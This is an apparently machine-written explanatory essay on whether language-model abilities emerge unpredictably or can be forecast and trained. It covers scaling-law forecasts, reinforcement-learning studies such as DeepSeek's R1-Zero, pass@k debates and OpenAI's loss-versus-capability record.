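OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The method has an inherent limit on the hardest problems because it needs a pass rate above zero from the small models, and very low rates are hard or impossible to estimate. This limit matters because an emergent ability would show up on problems that small models never solve.

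There was no comparable forecast for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

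More sampling can recover some of the missing problems. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes letting a model attempt a problem until it succeeds once or twice, then estimating its pass rate from the number of attempts. For the first row of the table above, each success would take about a thousand attempts. The method suits problems that random guessing never solves, so it does not work for multiple choice.

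### Smooth scores found after the jumps

CSET points out that the smooth scores were calculated after the jumps had been observed. This objection has some merit, because researchers who try enough measures can usually find one that makes existing results look smooth.

Several facts count against the suspicion that the metrics were hand-picked. The Brier score dates from 1950, BIG-Bench already included partial-credit metrics, and OpenAI made its forecasts before the result was known. The method can also be tested on GPT-3's three-digit addition, where models with 6 billion and 13 billion parameters scored 1% and 8%. Those scores give −ln(score) values of 4.61 and 2.53. A power law through these two points predicts about 0.34 at 175 billion parameters, which is a score of a little over 70%. The actual score was 80%, closer to that prediction than to the roughly 30% predicted by a straight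 line through the raw scores.

That is a good result for such a crude calculation, but it was made in hindsight and is fragile. If the smallest model had scored 2%, the same method would have given about 56%. The method would not have worked at all if that model had scored zero, because zero has no logarithm.

The argument also gives no way to tell in advance which tasks will be this predictable. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, points out that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she says. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes a particular difficulty in predicting multiple-choice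 performance to the probability that models assign to the wrong options.

### When only a complete answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defends all-or-nothing scoring. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and of no use to the person asking.

This is right about what users want, but it does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues. A smooth score can be worthless as a measure of usefulness and still be a good predictor of the score that matters. Wei accepts this and writes that such a substitute would be very significant if it let people predict the harsher metric, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. His 2022 paper had already warned that exact matching "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", but he and his coauthors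 had not been able to forecast the jumps by watching the loss improve in small models.

Success also becomes harder to forecast as tasks get longer if every step must be right. On a 100-step task that one mistake would ruin, a model that is 95% reliable at each step succeeds 0.6% of the time, one that is 99% reliable succeeds 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 90% of the time. A small error in forecasting per-step reliability therefore becomes a large error in forecasting success. A deeper problem, according to Windows on Theory, is that for many real tasks, people don't know how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. Original research, for example, doesn't come divided into steps the way addition comes divided into digits.

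### Jumps that survive a change of score

Some abilities still appear abruptly when researchers use finer-grained scores. Wei's clearest example is transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss has a large kink and BIG-Bench's partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same threshold. He also points to tasks such as Hindsight Neglect, where scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. The p^10 argument cannot explain that pattern, since a steadily rising p would never make scores fall.

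*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a more systematic test on two collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Its researchers took copies of models saved partway through pretraining and plotted three scores against the pretraining loss: accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the loss had dropped below a certain value. The researchers caution that the Brier score can improve without the model getting better at the task, because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. The probability of the correct choice does not depend on that division, and it began to improve at the same threshold.

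Schaeffer and colleagues can still answer that a smooth but steep curve looks like a kink when only a few points on it are known. Google's PaLM came in three sizes, each about eight times larger than the one before. Wei replies that developers do build models in steps that large, and that some behaviours are unpredictable even from a model with half the computing power. Wei's reply seems more relevant to anyone deciding whether to train the next model.

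The conference version of the Stanford paper allows that some abilities may really appear abruptly, while others only seem to because of the metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches the same conclusion. The review cites sharp transitions in continuous measures and, within single training runs, in models' internal representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before calling a jump real: using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing the solved examples, and looking for an internal quantity that changes before the score does.

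### Abilities nobody has thought to measure

Predicting an ability this way requires a test for it. To show how demanding that is, CSET cites an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which groups spent hundreds of hours drawing up and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. Developing and running such trials took almost a year after GPT-4's release. It would have been even harder to construct a smooth measure that people could use before training to predict the size at which a model starts to be a serious help with such plans. If no one has imagined an ability, there is no test for it, and so no score to make smoother.

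Loss can be measured without a list of tasks, which is part of its appeal to Pachocki. But no table converts loss into abilities, so researchers have had to find thresholds like those on the exam questions by training models past them. Schaeffer's assurance that general intelligence can be seen coming therefore depends on someone tracking the right quantity and knowing what value to watch for.

Loss is also predictable only under certain conditions. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models trained by the same method, but the trend over time can change as methods change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at about 0.156 a year since. Extending the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated the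 fall in 2026.

The same condition limits how much forecasting helps with design. Schaeffer and colleagues list the questions that made emergence seem important, including how to make desirable abilities appear sooner and keep undesirable ones from appearing. Better measurement can show that a model is close to doing ten-digit sums, but not which data or rewards would get it there, or how to stop it. A developer who changes the training method to obtain a different ability can no longer rely on the old curve and has to train a new set of small models to draw another.

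## The view that abilities can be produced on purpose

A developer who wants a particular ability can target it through the training data or the reward, rather than waiting for it to appear in a larger model. People have done this with two of the field's best-known surprises. Researchers can produce or prevent in-context learning in small experimental networks, and companies train their models to reason step by step.

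### Switching in-context learning on and off

Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples in its prompt, but researchers had trained other networks to do this years earlier. They reshuffled the labels in every training sequence, so a network could succeed only by using the labels in that sequence. In ordinary text, by contrast, most words keep roughly the same meaning from one page to the next. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for properties of ordinary text that might have the same effect as reshuffling.

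They considered three candidate properties of language. Words come in bursts, so a surname that appears once on a page will probably appear there again. Most words are rare. And many words change their meaning with the context. To test these, they built training sets with and without each property, using pictures instead of text. The pictures came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each.

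Each training sequence contained eight drawings of characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth drawing whose label a small transformer had to predict. A character usually kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could memorise it. In a "bursty" sequence, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the transformer could look up the label there. In the remaining sequences, the researchers picked the characters at random.

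Two tests showed which method a trained network was using. In the first, the network saw four drawings each of two new characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to the characters at random, and then had to label another drawing of one of them. Only a network that learned from the context could beat 50%. In the second, the network had to label a familiar character that was missing from the context, so only memory could help.

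The more bursty sequences the training set contained, the better the network learned from context and the worse it remembered. With 90% bursty sequences, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Learning from context required both bursty sequences and many characters. Giving each character several possible labels also helped, as did using more varied drawings of each character, which surprised the researchers. The varied drawings made the task harder, but they hampered memorising more than they hampered learning from context.

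Large language models can both learn from context and recall what they memorised in training. Chan and colleagues reproduced this combination by making some characters much more common than others in the training data. They made the frequency of the x-th most common character proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 0, all characters were equally common, and the network learned only from context. With a large α, it mostly memorised the common characters. With α = 1, it did both well, though the best value may depend on the training setup. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow the α = 1 curve.

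The architecture also mattered. When the researchers replaced the transformer with either of two older recurrent designs of the same size, the new network did no better than chance on unfamiliar characters under any combination of settings they tried.

This is strong evidence about what causes the ability, because the researchers changed one property at a time and the ability appeared or disappeared. It does not yet show how to produce the ability in a large language model. The networks were small, and some first learned from context but shifted towards memorising as training continued, so anyone using the method would also have to find out when to stop training.

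### From a prompting trick to a training target

By 2022 researchers were getting already trained models to produce chain-of-thought reasoning by putting worked solutions in the prompt, or by adding "Let's think step by step". In the same year others began training models to reason this way. They had a model write out its reasoning on many problems, kept the attempts that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the model on those, a method now called rejection fine-tuning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early methods stopped producing gains after a few rounds.

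OpenAI's o1, from 2024, showed that large-scale reinforcement learning could go much further. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its most informative experiment was a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a pretrained base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that human solutions might limit what the model would find. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, but gave no advice on how to reason. Training then repeated four steps:

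1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. A program gave each answer a reward r. One part was for being correct, which the program checked against a known solution or by running test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. Nothing graded the reasoning itself.
3. The program computed each answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.
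4. The training algorithm adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limited the size of each change and penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

This rule is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

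DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. Both scores are well above the human average. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its results and try alternative approaches. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training. In one published solution, it stops partway through some algebra, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and goes back over its steps.

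DeepSeek rewarded correct answers but wrote no rule about checking them. Checking presumably spread because answers that included it were correct more often. But at least one sharp rise in accuracy and answer length, at step 8,200, happened because the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer at that step.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. (Training by reward can have much worse side effects than this.)

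### The habits a base model needs

The same rewards can work much better on one model than on another. Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models had similarly low scores at first, but after 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 30%.

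The researchers traced the gap to four habits: checking intermediate results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed these habits before reinforcement learning, especially the first two, and Llama rarely did. To test whether the habits were the cause, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under the same rewards. It did just as well when every example solution was wrong but still showed the habits. When the examples were instead padded to the same length with meaningless filler, Llama performed about as well as it did without the fine-tuning.

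These examples all came from the game itself, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried a more general source. They searched a collection of mathematical web pages for the four habits, had a larger model rewrite the selected pages as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama again reached Qwen's level. Continued pretraining on similar text without the habits helped little.

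The experiment covers one game and two small models, and the researchers expect other tasks to depend on other habits. But after working out why one model learned and the other did not, they were able to give Llama the habits it lacked.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or elicit them?

Gandhi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. That fits Pachocki's view that later training mostly harnesses what pretraining created.

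Researchers usually test this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k for a large k measures how many it can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 40% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only A.

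Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved a share of problems within 128 attempts that was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

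Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the score at every k, so a developer can add reasoning patterns that a model lacks if another model already has them.

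Many researchers now accept this account. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) describes the field as largely settled on "sharpening", the idea that training makes a model more likely to use its best existing solutions. It tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. The internal signs of reasoning errors stayed flat, and the only detectable change came at the final answer. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports that Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 points at pass@1 but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at pass@64. The drop at pass@64 is weak evidence by itself, since on a test of 30 problems it would be a difference of one problem.

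A more basic weakness of pass@k is that a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts every solution is "already there". Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that their base models succeeded within 1,024 attempts or so, which is a practical number to run. That cutoff is reasonable but still a choice, and a solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is not much of an ability for anyone who can't tell which attempt is correct.

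A total can also hide both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the mathematics problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During reinforcement learning, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve other problems, and the losses increasingly offset the gains.

### Building new skills out of old ones

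The best evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know what the model could do before training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of made-up functions that transform strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model learned to combine pairs it had not seen combined, and then chains of more than two. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of this, and neither did reinforcement learning on single functions. Yuan and colleagues argue that the sharpening result holds only on tasks where the base model already does well, which leaves little room to see anything new.

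In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed in all 128 attempts. It learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, as the GRPO formula predicts. It began to learn when given partial credit for each test case that a program passed, but soon stalled with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to pass-or-fail. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but then its score rose sharply, and by the end it solved all of them.

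Neither experiment shows in detail what the model learned. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which a program can check every step the model takes. The task uses an artificial grammar in which certain strings of letters shrink to a single letter. They pretrained a small transformer on chains of single steps, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit within that limit.

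The model first got better at single steps, then began to merge them. If "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" can shrink to "a", and the model learned to write that as one move. After about 12,500 rounds of training, such shortcuts outnumbered the single steps. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model had solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, but after training it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

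Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems did worse because, as the record of steps shows, it copies everything in a successful solution, including any invalid step that did not make the answer wrong. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits under a similar length limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the circuits that exceeded the limit, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four levels of increasing difficulty, and all of these solutions used a valid shortcut. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a related shortcut that training had never required.

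This is good evidence of new procedures, but the length limit may exaggerate the contrast. The untrained model might have solved some of the problems step by step under a longer limit, but it lacked a short way to solve them.

### Why the experiments disagree

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new strategies. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation, using worked solutions whose reasoning went forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or mixed the two. Which direction works better depends on the puzzle. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to longer puzzles.

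| Direction of the worked solutions | Accuracy on longer puzzles before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both directions quickly learned which to use for which puzzle. The other two improved at most in the direction they had been taught, and neither discovered the other direction. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five puzzles worked if the earlier examples had included chains of two, and otherwise produced no improvement, so the model didn't learn to combine skills from scratch either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the string experiment.

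Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how often the model succeeds at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of at least three, where an unprepared model may almost never be right and so have nothing to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. After a warm-up on examples of combined functions, the model reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50%.

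The order of training matters too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning sharpens a model already fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, but improves both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model. Combining skills also works beyond toy tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems in pairs and trained models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on them. On problems joined in threes, the largest model reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5% after the usual training on single problems.

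So reinforcement learning can do more than elicit abilities a model already has. Often it only makes a model more reliable, particularly on standard mathematics problems that the model can already sometimes solve. But with suitable tasks and some partial success to build on, it can assemble procedures that the base model practically never produces. There is less evidence that it can produce a wholly new kind of solution. Sun and colleagues found that their trained models struggled with problems that required one, and *OMEGA* (2025) reported accuracy near zero on most such problems in mathematics. Those results are more than a year old and do not establish a limit for today's largest models.

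The dispute matters less for design than it first seems, because developers can change what the base model contains. Gandhi and colleagues added the missing habits by training on text chosen to show them. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that shortcuts appeared only if pretraining had included runs of consecutive shrinking steps; the same number of scattered steps was not enough. A developer who knows which ingredients a skill needs can put them in first and reward the combination afterwards, but identifying those ingredients is the hard part.

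### The sense in which these abilities are designed

DeepSeek designed R1-Zero's training to produce correct answers to problems that a program can check, and it succeeded. The company did not set out to produce self-checking, although a developer could now do that too by selecting training text in which people check their work.

The recipes came from experiment. Sun and colleagues found theirs after two simpler rewards failed. DeepSeek had to find a workable limit on each update, and reports that setting it too low hurts performance and setting it too high can make training unstable. Microsoft AI (2026) says it relied on "empirically-driven iterative improvements" to the architecture and data when pretraining its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Theory helped in places. The GRPO formula explains why a model that always fails learns nothing, and Chan and colleagues began with a hypothesis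 about language that turned out to be right. Such knowledge rules out some recipes without testing, but researchers still have to test the rest to find out which work.

The mechanism is the least designed part, because the networks learned it. Abdulsalam and colleagues could list their model's shortcuts only because they had built a task where they could check every step. The choice of target also depended partly on discovery, since companies began training models to reason at length only after people had found, by trying prompts, that it helped.

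## How well the abilities of larger models have been forecast

A developer choosing which abilities to train for would like to know which ones the next, larger model will have without being trained for them specifically. Developers can try to forecast the model's loss from the computing power used to train it, its score on an existing test from its loss, or which abilities it will have that no earlier model had. A method that works for one of these forecasts may be useless for another.

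Forecasts of loss, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, have been the most accurate, at least when the training method stays the same. But people use a model for its abilities, so the value of a loss forecast depends on how closely ability follows loss.

### Models with the same loss

Two models that learned from the same text and have the same average loss on a collection of text seem to make surprisingly similar mistakes, although one could in principle be better at predicting arithmetic and the other at predicting French. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compared transformers that differed in size and amount of training data but had reached the same pretraining loss, and found that they did about equally well on a range of tasks. According to Lourie and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that the match holds across changes in a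 model's size, architecture, training settings and even its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

Researchers who followed Meta's OPT models through training found something similar for individual tokens. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, yet those at the same perplexity were improving most on much the same tokens. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly seem to pass through similar stages.

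This regularity makes forecasting simpler, because a forecaster can plot a score against loss alone instead of working out how it depends on size, data and architecture separately. The forecaster can then use a scaling law to estimate the loss a larger model will reach. As before, this works only if someone has already tested a model at that loss.

The condition about data also matters, because models trained on different text can have different abilities at the same loss. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) compared two series of open models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, that differ only in their training text. They measured the loss of both on the same separate collection of web pages. On a test of exam questions and a test of everyday knowledge, the V2 models began to beat chance at a higher loss than the V1 models did.

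Ivanov uses an extreme case to show that the definition of loss doesn't guarantee that loss will match ability. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives some true tokens a probability of zero. Its perplexity is therefore infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Real models are nothing like this, but developers frequently change their training data, often because they want different abilities, and each change may require a new curve.

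### Why scores on single tests are hard to extrapolate

Lourie and colleagues describe attempts to find scaling laws for particular tasks as a mixed success. In 2025, Lourie found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. A task score depends on several stages of training and on the details of the test, so errors in predicting each of these add up in the forecast. Better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. A forecaster would also need to know beforehand which tasks scale reliably.

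A model's average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than its performance on one. One group trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters and fitted a power law relating a model's perplexity to its average error over many tasks. Tasks improve at different points, so a jump on one barely changes the average. For the same reason, the average is of little use for forecasting a single skill, such as writing exploits.

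Multiple-choice tests are a special case, and in 2024 Schaeffer and several other researchers worked out why. The test program turns the model's token probabilities into a grade in several steps:

1. It takes the log probability of the right option, which is the quantity closest to the loss.
2. It converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. It divides by the total probability of all the options on offer, to get the right option's share.
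4. It gives a mark if that share is the largest.

The relation between the score and the model's scale weakens over these steps, mainly because the third step introduces the wrong options. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a larger model will give the right option a probability of 0.40. If the most probable wrong option gets 0.45, the model fails the question, and if it gets 0.15, the model passes. The forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change with scale. A forecast of loss does not provide this, because the loss on a token depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next.

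This explanation also weakens the case for the Brier score, an earlier remedy that had made some jumps disappear, because it depends on the same wrong options. A score can smooth out a jump on a graph and still be too noisy to extrapolate for a single task.

### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

All these methods work best once some existing model has begun to succeed at the task. Snell and colleagues tried to predict when a larger model would beat chance in the harder case where every available model is still at chance. Smoother scores would not have been enough, because on two of their four tests the jump remained even when they scored the probability of the correct answer.

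The method relies on the observation that a weak model may start to beat chance on a task after fine-tuning on examples of it, even though a model of the same strength fails when it only sees a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning thus moves the jump in performance to smaller or less trained models, where researchers can observe it, and more fine-tuning data moves it to still weaker models.

To turn this into a forecast, they described each jump with a bent line:

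score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the jump begins. While L is above E, the score stays flat at B. Once L falls below E, the score rises at a rate set by A. They then needed to know how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples, and found that this formula fitted well:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are numbers to be fitted. They used copies of a single 3-billion-parameter model, saved at regular intervals during pretraining. Because models with equal loss behave alike, these copies can replace many separately trained models. They fine-tuned the copies on different-sized subsets of a task's examples, tested each one and fitted both formulas together. The smallest subsets that still produced a jump, often a few hundred examples, were the most informative because they were closest to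 no fine-tuning. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The value of E at that point is the forecast loss at which a model should begin to succeed from prompting alone.

When prompted, none of the 3-billion-parameter copies did noticeably better than chance, but models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did by the end of their training. Snell and colleagues kept the larger models' results out of the fit and used them to check the forecast. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss value, the margin they had set for success. They then left out more and more of the stronger copies to see how early they could have made the forecast.

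| Test | What it asks | How far ahead the forecast worked (ratio of training compute) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether an English sentence is acceptable | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These forecasts did predict jumps, which many people had thought impossible, but only over a short range. Even the best would not have spanned the gap between one of Google's PaLM models and the next. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 spanned a factor of a thousand, though only for problems that small models sometimes solved. The range on GSM8K is also slightly overstated, because one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded. The larger models already existed when the researchers made their forecasts. The researchers also compared several versions of the formula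 on the same four tests, so the forecasts might be less accurate on a new test.

The researchers also tried one forecast whose answer was not yet known. APPS is a collection of difficult programming problems, of which Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16%. By fine-tuning all three models on part of the collection, the researchers estimated that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve such problems from a prompt at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast remains untested because checking it would require a larger model trained on the same data. Here a difference of only 0.15 in loss separates the 70-billion-parameter model from one more than four times its size, so a margin of 0.1 can cover a wide range of model sizes.

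The method may be more promising as a design tool. It correctly forecast from the 3-billion-parameter copies alone that the OpenLLaMA V2 models would start to beat chance on MMLU before the V1 models. A developer could compare two sets of training data in this way without paying to train two large models. Using forecasts to target an ability is probably more valuable than knowing exactly where a jump will occur.

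Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the jump. It might speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later, or it might bring out an ability that is already latent. They warn that the method may not carry over to other architectures, or to agents that have to combine many skills. The method also needs a test and a set of examples for each ability.

### OpenAI's record of loss and abilities

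The best-known evidence for abilities nobody has named is the history Pachocki published in November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article from the German technology site KIberblick, lists the values beside the abilities Pachocki associates with them.

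| Model | Log-perplexity | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Usable chain-of-thought reasoning, from which reasoning models started |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | "Groundbreaking" results on open mathematical problems |
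| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities that will change the field, of a kind he does not know |

Perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the newest model, where a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely candidates for each token. Such a small change can accompany very different abilities because code is full of tokens that any decent model can predict, such as closing brackets, and these keep the average low. The remaining loss comes disproportionately from tokens that are hard to predict without understanding what the program does.

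How much a further fall in loss matters depends on the lowest loss possible, which nobody knows. KIberblick lists this among the weaknesses Pachocki admits. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible value on this code were 0.6, but only a seventh if it were 0.2.

There are doubts about the measurements too. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the figures may not account for the new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces raises it. For example, a total loss of 100 averages 1.0 over 100 tokens but 1.11 over 90. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Recent models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss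 on code in particular. Ivanov's results make this last concern seem less serious, because among 19 open models it made little difference whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other material.

### Abilities that changed while the loss did not

A bigger difficulty is that, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss hardly changed over a long stretch in the middle of OpenAI's record, the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. During that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, reproduces figures that show the effect. The last column is a general index of capability.

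| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Forecasting these models' strength from loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 first and GPT-4o level with o1. The mismatch between loss and strength is milder among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

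Pachocki concedes that training models to reason greatly raises their abilities without lowering their perplexity. His table suggests an explanation: GPT-4's loss was low enough to make useful chains of thought possible, and later training built on that. This may well be right, and it would make loss a guide to what post-training can achieve. Gandhi and colleagues' experiments with Countdown also fit the idea that a base model needs certain habits first. But o1 appeared a year and a half after GPT-4 at practically the same loss, so nobody could have used the loss to predict when reasoning models would arrive or how good they would be.

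Loss predicts ability better when combined with other information. Ivanov fitted a formula that estimates an open reasoning model's score on a general index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. These accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The date presumably stands in for improvements in post-training. But the formula was fitted to 19 models that already existed, and an index score doesn't show which tasks a model can do.

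### The acceleration of 2026

Forecasting from loss also requires forecasting the loss itself, which became much harder when OpenAI's trend broke in early 2026. Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimate that the loss has since fallen about seven times as fast as before. This figure is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets anything from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend.

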